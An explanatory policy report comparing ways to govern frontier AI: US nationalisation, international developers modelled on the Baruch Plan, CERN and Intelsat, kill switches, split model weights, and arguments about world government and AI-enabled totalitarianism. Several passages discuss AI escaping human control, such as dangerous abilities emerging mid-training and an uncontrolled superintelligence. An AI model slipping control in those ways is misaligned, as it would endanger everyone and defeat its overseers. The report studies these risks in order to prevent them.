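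According to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, the British MP Al Carns said a foreign government turned off the model while British researchers were studying it and hospitals were testing it. The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted a joint European effort like the one that created the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of Oxford thought Europe could not match the American models and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

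When the EU's most senior digital official went to Washington to join Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, his main request was guaranteed access to advanced chips and models. He did not get even an informal promise, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. Reiners nevertheless considers the "kill switch" fears overblown. He argues that the administration reacted hastily to a reported flaw with the only legal tool it had, and that it has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies than shutting down America's most profitable companies.

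That reassurance depends on there being many developers and on their being private companies. The shutdown was costly for Anthropic, so it had a strong reason to get its foreign customers back. A developer that depended on government funding would have less reason to do so. Customers could also switch to other American models in June. If there had been only one Western developer, their alternatives would have been older, weaker or Chinese models. Competition protected them only partly, though. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request that month, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

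Foreign shareholders would have had no more access to the models than other foreigners. Under Bostrom's plan, a Canadian pension fund could have owned part of Anthropic while the fund's staff were barred from using the company's best models. Bostrom foresees that the host government may restrict sales for security reasons, and says that shareholders would still keep their profits and votes.

Allies would need rights that the US government could not withdraw at short notice, such as a treaty guarantee of access, seats on the project's board or copies of the models stored in their own countries. The more of these rights they obtained, the more the project would resemble one owned by many states. Without them, European governments would have good reason to build their own models, and then the West would no longer have a single developer.

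### Whether the American companies could merge

The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how a merger would happen. As Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, the US government started and ran the bomb project itself. It therefore had no established companies to buy out. The bomb cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money, and investors value each leading AI developer at many times that amount. The government would have to pay compensation, and a president could not simply take the companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

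A consortium would cost less, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete for the same customers and researchers, would have to cooperate. Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in May 2026, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Public shareholders would expect a high price for giving up the company's independence. If the government licensed only one company, it would have to choose among firms whose models keep overtaking one another, and the companies it rejected would almost certainly sue.

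Staffing would be another obstacle. In 2022 the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. A project that admitted only Americans with security clearances would lose much of the talent it was meant to bring together, and some of the researchers it excluded might go to work for China.

Political support is growing but is still far from sufficient. In October, Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has said customers will sue Anthropic and OpenAI unless the government nationalises the two companies, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman want more federal oversight, but neither has asked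 for nationalisation. Adam Thierer argues against any government control of AI in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Trump administration likes the comparison with the Manhattan Project, and its energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", but the administration has not proposed merging the companies.

Aschenbrenner was partly right about the direction of events. By the end of 2026 the US government had blocked one company's models and asked another to limit a launch, and his deadline for a merger was still one to two years away. But so far officials have gained this influence while leaving the companies separate, which supports Hadshar and Davidson's view that a government can be heavily involved without creating a monopoly. They also doubt that rising costs will force a merger, because if AGI earns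 more than twice what it costs to develop, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit.

A major attack or a sudden Chinese breakthrough could change the politics quickly. Without such an event, the government could still get many of the benefits of a single developer by using its power over several companies. It could require strong security at all of them and make them seek approval before training a much more capable model, a possibility Hadshar and Davidson raise. It could also hold a "golden share" in each company that would let it veto decisions that threatened public safety, an option Kim describes in *Why we need a TVA for AI*. None of these measures would require the government to choose a winner or buy out the losers, and foreign customers would still have more than one American supplier.

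## The case for a single international AI developer

If several states owned the only developer allowed to build AGI, it would have no rival to race against, and none of its owners could use AGI alone to dominate the others. A merger of American companies would achieve neither, because China would keep competing and the US government alone would control the merged company's AGI. The United States made a similar proposal in 1946, that an international body should own the world's most dangerous nuclear facilities, but it failed within a year.

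### The Baruch Plan

The plan began with a group of consultants to the State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In March 1946 they recommended an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly on most major nuclear work. They relied less on inspecting national plants than on having the Authority run the plants itself, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Inspectors would then not have to work out whether a country was misusing a plant that makes bomb material, because finding any such plant outside the Authority's control would be enough to show a violation.

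Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the Authority control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, own or manage all potentially dangerous work, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise cheating.

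Baruch also added penalties that no country could veto. The consultants had left penalties out for fear of suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. In private, some delegates called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

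Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and then discuss how to check compliance. He refused to give up the veto. In November Stalin approved an offer of permanent inspections, but placed them within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals got no further because the Soviet Union could block them in the Security Council.

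Each side's plan would have left the other exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs and the support of most UN members. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called it a device for preserving the American monopoly. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

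Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the plan as a whole, because they wanted the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

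They also warn against drawing firm conclusions about AI from one case. Today's great powers know more about each other, and their interests are less completely opposed. But private companies lead AI development, no AI disaster has shocked the world as Hiroshima did, and nuclear activity is easier to detect. A nuclear power also gains little from more weapons once it can be sure of striking back, whereas a lead in AI may keep growing in value. Supply chains, however, make AI easier to control. The nuclear goods that exporting countries restrict have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

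Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. After that plan failed, the International Atomic Energy Agency took the narrower approach. Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, an alliance of ten non-profits, still campaigns for a monopoly.

### MAGIC, a laboratory with the sole right to build AGI

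In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They think checking a model after training is too late, because dangerous abilities may appear during training, so someone has to watch the run and be able to stop it. MAGIC would in effect ban advanced AI development everywhere else, and Miotti now campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

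Outside the facility, training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, the same limit as the upper cap in MIRI's draft agreement. Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger runs, which the companies could do fairly easily because they already track how much computing their customers use. Later, members would register advanced chips and refuse to sell them to states that had not joined. Many existing models exceed the limit, so MAGIC would now have to shut down work that large companies depend on.

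Researchers at the international developer would first try to match the abilities of existing models with designs whose limits they understood, rather than simply training ever larger models. They would move on only after proving those designs safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for such designs, and that they would probably perform worse than ordinary models. A developer with competitors could not accept the weaker performance, which is a large part of the case for a monopoly.

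The facility's discoveries could be dangerous. If a method for giving a small model the abilities of a large one leaked, others might use it to make the largest models far stronger. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with member states. Members would instead receive finished products, beginning with scientific results such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share once found.

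The proposal doesn't specify how members would vote, and it leaves aside whether governments would accept the ban. The lack of voting rules is a serious omission in a body meant to prevent domination, because someone would have to decide when a system was safe and who could use it. *Taking control* (2023), which develops the same idea, would also give MAGIC the job of preventing illegal AI development elsewhere, so MAGIC would help enforce its own monopoly.

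### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Supporters of very different projects use the phrase "CERN for AI". Some want a joint laboratory that studies only safety. Others want countries to pool their money and chips to build frontier models, without restricting other developers. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for a monopoly, but it is a poor one because CERN has no exclusive right to its field. Its founding convention also bars military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, whereas an AGI monopoly would have to keep many of its results secret.

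*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed pooling plan. The plan is for "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers, data and chips but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone. A joint project would have a few core sites and also use members' data centres. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions.

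They would have to close a very large gap in computing power. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. Abecassis and colleagues expected five planned European centres to add at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. They projected that the cost of a leading training run would grow from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, but noted that Amodei expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. The project would also depend on American chips, so the US government could restrict it.

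The talent argument for a single international developer is weaker than it first looks. It relies on a count in which 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes everyone born in such a country, even those who now work in California.

A pooled project could give its members a model that the US government couldn't switch off, and more influence in negotiations over AI rules. It would not end the AI race, because it wouldn't restrict other developers and would add another competitor. Supporters would answer that their aim is to escape dependence on the United States, and that even if the project's models lagged behind the most advanced ones, Europe and its partners would gain better data centres and more researchers.

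### Intelsat and the Forethought proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a different model, the satellite consortium Intelsat. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries agreed to jointly own a global communications network. Members invested in the network and received satellite service, profits and technical information. An American company, COMSAT, managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites.

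Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and guaranteed it a majority. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, so the United States usually had to win some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, this extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

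The consortium launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited region in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. It was close to a monopoly for over a decade. New terms in 1973 limited the United States to 40% of the votes and ended COMSAT's control of management.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill adapts this arrangement. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its closest intelligence partners, and with the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply the chip industry. Other states, including China, could buy shares. Taiwan could also invest but would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

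| | MAGIC | Pooled "CERN for AI" | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that signs, perhaps led by the United States and China | Countries with AI resources, other than the United States and China | Nine founders, then anyone who invests and accepts the rules |
| Votes | Not specified | Left to the founders | By shares held, with 52% for the United States |
| Site | One facility in a neutral country such as Singapore, or a few linked laboratories | A few core sites and members' data centres | Half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding countries |
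| Security | No internet connection, divided teams, closely monitored staff | Fewer foreign-owned data centres | Weights split among the founders, and kill switches |
| Benefits | Shared equitably among members | Access to models and licences | Profits by investment, with 10% of shares for countries in good standing |
| Outside projects | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed | Need permission above 10²⁷ FLOP |

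MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. A training run of that size would occupy about 320,000 H100s for three months, at the speed used earlier in this report. Countries that respected the limit without joining would be "in good standing". They could use the project's public models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

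The shares reserved for countries in good standing are modest. Half of them would be split equally among those countries and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, India, with almost 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of all shares. MacAskill accepts that the plan is unfair to most of humanity, but thinks the United States would reject anything that gave it less influence.

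The voting rules determine whether the plan would restrain the United States. The other founders would together hold 15% of the shares, and investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model or setting its goals, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of five others.

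MacAskill's draft treaty, however, includes only the requirement for two thirds of the votes. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and could take even major decisions alone. To prevent this, governments would need to write the requirement for five allies into the treaty.

### A narrower monopoly, and a month to negotiate

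A monopoly on all frontier AI would also delay systems that could help people cope with the dangers. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes a narrower monopoly, covering only very large training runs that aim to produce dangerous abilities. He worries most about AI that can do AI research, because each generation could then build the next one faster, leading to a burst of progress he calls an intelligence explosion. His proposal would also cover AI that could design better chips or engineer pathogens.

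Companies could keep building other advanced models, and governments could encourage the most useful ones with grants, prizes or promises to buy them. MacAskill's examples include AI that forecasts events, analyses policies or finds treaties that benefit both sides. Companies would have less reason to resist this narrower monopoly, and countries outside the project would have less reason to race.

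It might be hard to say which models are restricted. A model that writes software well can also help write the software that trains AI, and coding tools are among the developers' main products. Someone might also train a permitted model further until it could do forbidden work. MacAskill points out that governments prosecute fraud without defining every form of it in advance. Only a few companies can afford such large training runs, so the project could place its own supervisors inside each one. He still isn't sure the approach is technically feasible.

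The other companion idea is a global convention. Governments would agree in advance on signs that an intelligence explosion was starting, such as test scores, investment or economic growth, and a panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed the threshold. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the possible rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police.

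Forethought argues for waiting until then because the danger would be clearer to politicians, delegates could use better AI, and no country would yet be powerful enough to ignore the rest. It adds that losing a month would matter little to the United States if its lead were as long as nine months. But the lead might be shorter, rivals could use the month to steal models, and the United States might later become strong enough to break any treaty it had signed. A reader of the proposal also objected that the panel might mistake ordinary progress for an intelligence explosion.

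One month is very short for such an agenda. Delegates in San Francisco took two months to finish the UN Charter in 1945, and they started from a draft the great powers had negotiated the year before. MacAskill expects most of the drafting to happen before the convention for the same reason, so the plan would work best if governments had already agreed on most of the terms when it opened.

### Why the leading country would share control

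MacAskill's main answer is that the United States would give up very little. Its allies would help pay for training runs that might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and would supply researchers and chips. They could also apply pressure by withholding chip-making machines, closing their markets or starting a rival project. MacAskill thinks these threats would become more credible if leaders expected an intelligence explosion, because countries left out might lose all their power. But American leaders who expected AGI to decide who ran the world would also have the most to gain by keeping it to themselves.

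Intelsat shows that a country with a large technical lead will sometimes share control without much pressure. The United States wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and keep the telephone company AT&T from building its own satellite system, and it needed ground stations on foreign soil. To develop AGI, it needs chips made with Dutch machines in Taiwanese factories, so its partners have more bargaining power than they had in the 1960s. They would lose some of that power if the United States built up its own chip industry or already owned enough chips to develop AGI.

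Timing might also work against the allies. The Europeans accepted weak terms in 1964 because they expected to catch up and get better ones later, which they did. MacAskill's treaty would likewise be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But if AGI made the United States much stronger, its partners would have less power in the second negotiation than in the first, so they would have to secure their most important protections at the start.

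The kill switches are meant to let all the founders' leaders shut down the project's data centres if the United States tried to seize them. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse this, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. This weaker protection would be easier for the United States to accept, because its own chips would keep running if the other founders destroyed theirs.

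China would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946. It would have to stop its largest training runs while a group dominated by the United States continued, and it could not outvote that group after joining. MAGIC offers more to China, which could help lead the project from the start and would not have to work in a rival's laboratory, since the site would be on neutral ground. But the United States would have to share its most valuable technology with its main rival. MacAskill left China out of the founding group because he presumed that Washington would not accept it.

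### Whether the model would be safer from thieves

Like a merged American developer, an international one would have fewer systems to defend than several companies. Hausenloy and colleagues also think it could keep its secrets, and point out that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The public didn't know what the project was, but the Soviet Union did, and it used information from spies at Los Alamos to build its own bomb, as the Los Alamos National Laboratory acknowledges. One of the spies, Klaus Fuchs, came with the British team, so an ally's vetting had failed to protect the project.

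An international developer would depend on each country to vet the staff it sent. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multilateral project might be unable to keep the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. The MAGIC proposal addresses this by letting many countries join the ban while admitting few people to the laboratory. However, if fewer countries had staff inside, the others would have to take more on trust.

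MacAskill would encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that two thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. One suitable method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides a key in a curve. In a simple version with three countries, the key is 7, the curve is the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and the countries receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two countries can draw the line and read off 7 where *x* is zero, but a single point fits every possible key. To require six founders out of nine, the project would use a curve with powers up to *x*⁵, which takes six points to determine.

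This protects a stored model well, both from thieves and from a founder that wants it for itself. It protects a running model much less, because the chips need the weights in usable form and half of the chips would be in the United States. Encryption also cannot protect the training methods that researchers know. MAGIC would forbid its scientists from working on similar projects after they left, but a government that wanted their knowledge would be unlikely to enforce that rule.

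### What happens if the monopoly loses control

A monopoly could take as long as it needed to make its systems safe. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader whose nearest rival is far enough behind takes every precaution available. But the model assumes that taking every precaution is enough, and nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. A monopoly would also remove the scrutiny, and possibly the protection, that rival developers provide.

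In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Scher and colleagues at MIRI judged that every path they had considered carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, except building the means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. MAGIC differs from their proposed halt mainly in keeping one laboratory open. If researchers need advanced systems to learn how to control them, that laboratory might shorten the halt. Otherwise, it would continue the most dangerous work, and a single error there could cause a catastrophe.

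The Forethought proposal is riskier in this respect than MAGIC, because its project would aim to build superintelligence and would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks a long lead would justify that, because the project could pause at the most dangerous moments and use AI researchers to work on safety. That only helps if the project does pause. China might also refuse to join or keep training in secret, which would renew the pressure to continue.

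MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal. He now thinks that using AI to do AI research may speed up progress less than he once expected, and that companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly. He published the proposal as unfinished work that he did not plan to pursue, mainly so that governments would have a design ready if a crisis suddenly made them want one.

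The design would still need stronger rules for stopping work. Deploying a model counts as a major decision, but starting or continuing a training run does not, so the United States could decide that alone. Its partners would have some influence through a safety policy, which requires a two-thirds vote, but the draft doesn't specify who would decide whether a particular run complied with the policy.

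## World government and the legitimacy of a global authority

Under every design described so far, some government could veto a decision, leave or never join. A world government would remove those options, because it would make law for everybody and have the police and soldiers to enforce it. After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell argued for one, fearing that sovereign states with nuclear weapons would sooner or later use them. Almost no AI proposal goes this far. MIRI's halt, the certification schemes and the international developers would all leave states their own armies, taxes and courts. Yet advocates of these designs often say that one reckless project anywhere could ruin everyone, and the case for world government starts from the same claim.

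### When one refusal is too many

Suppose a single uncontrolled AI project could destroy civilisation, and each state able to host such a project has a 1% chance of hosting one in a given year. With ten such states, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If computing became so cheap that all 193 UN members could host one, the chance would be 86%. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores how governments influence one another, but it shows why a treaty among the leading states protects less as the technology spreads. Since states can stay out of a treaty or leave it, only an authority that no state could leave or veto would have the right to stop all of them.

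Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), sets out the underlying argument more carefully. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The argument has five steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
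2. Three things make up that condition. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
3. Most remedies are only partial. Governments can't stop all research, secrets leak or other scientists rediscover them, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.
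4. That leaves two general remedies: extremely effective policing within states, and global governance strong enough to hold when a state badly wants to defect.
5. Some technologies would be so destructive that even one state without adequate safeguards would be too many, so a global institution would have to be able to compel every state.

Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, the world would have about 8,000 attackers. Halving that number would reduce the risk of catastrophe only slightly. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million and so on. Each tenfold step cuts the number of attackers needed for a catastrophe by a factor of ten, so halving the number of attackers offsets only 0.3 of a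 step (log₁₀ 2). If the uncertainty covers three to six steps, the risk falls by 5 to 10 percentage points, in line with Bostrom's own estimate.

AI could threaten civilization in more than one of the ways Bostrom describes. He lists it among the technologies that might give an advantage to whichever state attacked first. A model that taught anyone to make a pandemic virus would be more like his hypothetical nuclear bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that, given that danger, a state that refused to watch its citizens closely, even out of respect for their privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. His example of sufficient surveillance is a tag with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear, with AI checking the recordings.

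Bostrom doesn't recommend this. He regards it as an open question whether the urn holds a black ball, and thinks the argument for stronger global governance is only as strong as the probability that it does. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, the essayist argued that very good vaccines or protective equipment could defeat an engineered virus without mass surveillance. AI that repairs software faster than attackers can break it might similarly defeat cyberattacks. Nobody has an equivalent defence against an uncontrolled superintelligence, so that scenario best supports the argument for stronger global governance.

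Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball is in sight, because disaster could follow a clear warning within days, while decades of effort have brought only limited nuclear disarmament. This is a good reason to prepare emergency powers early, but also a reason not to rely on a world state, which would take the longest to build. Even neighbouring European countries with similar political systems needed four decades to get from a common market in coal and steel to the European Union.

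### Singletons

A world state is only one kind of authority that nobody could refuse. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the broader term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, or even a moral code that nearly everyone followed and enforced.

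The United States and China could block each other on MIRI's proposed two-member council, and both would keep their armies, so the council would not be a singleton. A national project that reached superintelligence first might become a singleton without anyone voting for it.

Bostrom's main argument for a good singleton is that it could solve problems that independent rivals may not be able to. It could end arms races, or stop one group from using a decisive technical lead to seize most of the world's resources. He thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because political units have grown over the centuries from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and alliances. Recent history gives less support to this trend, as UN membership has risen from 51 states in 1945 to 193, mostly because empires broke up.

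He also named the main risk, which is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does. When there are many states, the others can overtake one that goes bad, take in its refugees or set a better example.

### Tyranny with no outside world

Immanuel Kant raised a similar fear in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that laws lose force as the territory under one government grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states that would prevent war without coercing its members, and later wrote that they should be able to dissolve it at any time. Technology has weakened his point about distance, because a government can now watch and command people on the other side of the world. A global despotism might therefore no longer end in collapse.

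Bryan Caplan, an economist, made the modern version of the argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He observes that Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, even while millions starved. Their regimes softened only under successors who were unwilling to go on as before. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let markets in, and Gorbachev's reforms ran out of control. Caplan thinks the most important reason for the successors' unwillingness was that people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this. A regime can close its borders, as North Korea has, but then it falls behind and may become easy to overthrow. A world state would face neither problem, because its officials would have no better-off country to compare it with and no rival could overtake it.

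Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall and 25% if it fell to one. He admits that these figures involve guesswork. If 5% is the average over all cases, he can have given a single world state at most a 20% chance (5 ÷ 25), and that case could account for nearly all the risk. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by a careers charity, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, also with great uncertainty.

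Ilya Somin, a law professor, adds two objections in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*. People can sometimes escape a bad national government by moving, but nobody could leave a world state. Voters who already know little about their own government would know even less about one that ruled eight billion people. According to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, most citizens of a world state founded in the next century or so would never have lived in an established democracy.

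Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was that it could later become totalitarian.

### Whether AI could make it permanent

Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and use force. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million citizens, and on 9 October the security forces in Leipzig did not attack a crowd of about 70,000. AI could read every message without human staff, and armed machines could replace soldiers who might refuse an order. A ruler could also leave enforcement to systems that do not age and whose goals do not change, which would solve the problem of succession. Caplan had imagined cruder methods, such as brain scans to find disloyal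 officials and medicine to keep a leader alive. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that institutions run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of aims for millions of years or longer.

A permanent tyranny that relied on AI would need very capable systems that reliably obeyed the ruler, and nobody yet knows how to build them. The fear that researchers won't learn how in time is a main reason for wanting a global authority. Loss of control and permanent tyranny are therefore partly alternative risks. But a government could build a surveillance state with weaker AI that it can already control, and an authority founded to prevent loss of control might still be in power when researchers learned to make more capable systems obedient.

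Caplan's figures imply that moving from many countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. If tyranny and extinction are equally bad, a world state would be worth having only if it lowered the risk of extinction by roughly that much or more. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% would therefore reject a world state, while someone who puts it at 60% might accept one if no weaker body would be enough. Caplan agrees that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action, but he thinks people have usually exaggerated such dangers and that drastic cures have often made things worse.

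### Federal powers, narrow mandates and expiry dates

In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) replies to critics of global government that anarchy has risks too. This is a fair point, but it does not settle how to limit the power of a global authority.

A federation would give the centre a few listed powers and leave the rest to member states. Countries would keep their own courts, newspapers and elections, and people could still move between them. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve such variety as a safeguard. This would restore some of the comparison that Caplan values, as long as the centre respected the division of powers. It may not respect it for long. American federal spending has grown from about 3% of the economy in the 1920s to more than 20% now, although the constitution's list of federal powers has barely changed.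 Leaving the armies in national hands would be a stronger safeguard, but a powerful member could then defy the centre, which would no longer be an authority that nobody can refuse.

A narrow mandate fits Bostrom's argument better than a world state does. The vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the ability to prevent the devastation of civilisation, and gives no reason to centralise schools, taxes or trade. Caplan doubts that such mandates stay narrow. He argues that a world environmental agency strong enough to succeed would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An authority that only approved training runs in a few dozen data centres would interfere much less. MIRI's draft would interfere more than that authority because it limits research and small groups of chips, and its rules would have to tighten as training methods improved.

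Governments could also make an authority's powers lapse unless members renewed them. The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community expired on schedule in 2002 after 50 years, by which time the European Union had taken over the Community's work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. In both cases governments had to decide what would happen when the term ended, but they kept the powers they found useful. If a ban on large AI training runs had a known expiry date, companies could also prepare to race on the day it ended. Governments might do better to let inspections continue by default and require a vote to renew only the harshest powers, such as banning research.

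### What makes an international body legitimate

Even an authority with limited powers needs to be legitimate. A legitimate institution has the right to rule, meaning that others have good reason to follow its rules even when they dislike a particular one. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reject requiring the consent of every state as a test of legitimacy because it would give tyrannies a veto. They also reject requiring global democracy, which no institution could achieve in the foreseeable future because no worldwide political community exists and many states are not democratic.

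Votes in a global democracy are also hard to divide fairly. With one vote per state, as in the UN General Assembly, countries with about 8% of the world's people can form a two-thirds majority. If each person had one vote instead, Indians would outnumber Americans by more than four to one. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise for a world assembly, giving each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population. The chance that one voter decides a close national election is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so this rule gives people everywhere about the same influence. India would have about twice as many votes as the United States.

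Buchanan and Keohane's own standard comes down to five tests:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights must consent to the institution, and go on consenting.
- The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery.
- It must provide benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, and no feasible alternative should offer much greater ones.
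- Its conduct must match its stated goals and procedures.
- It must give outsiders enough information to judge it, justify its main decisions in public, and let critics challenge its goals and the question of whom it answers to.

The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme did badly on the fourth test, integrity. It let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food, but more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. The fifth test, transparency, helps people apply the others, because insiders always know more than outsiders. Buchanan and Keohane would presume that an institution is illegitimate if it keeps withholding the information people need to judge it.

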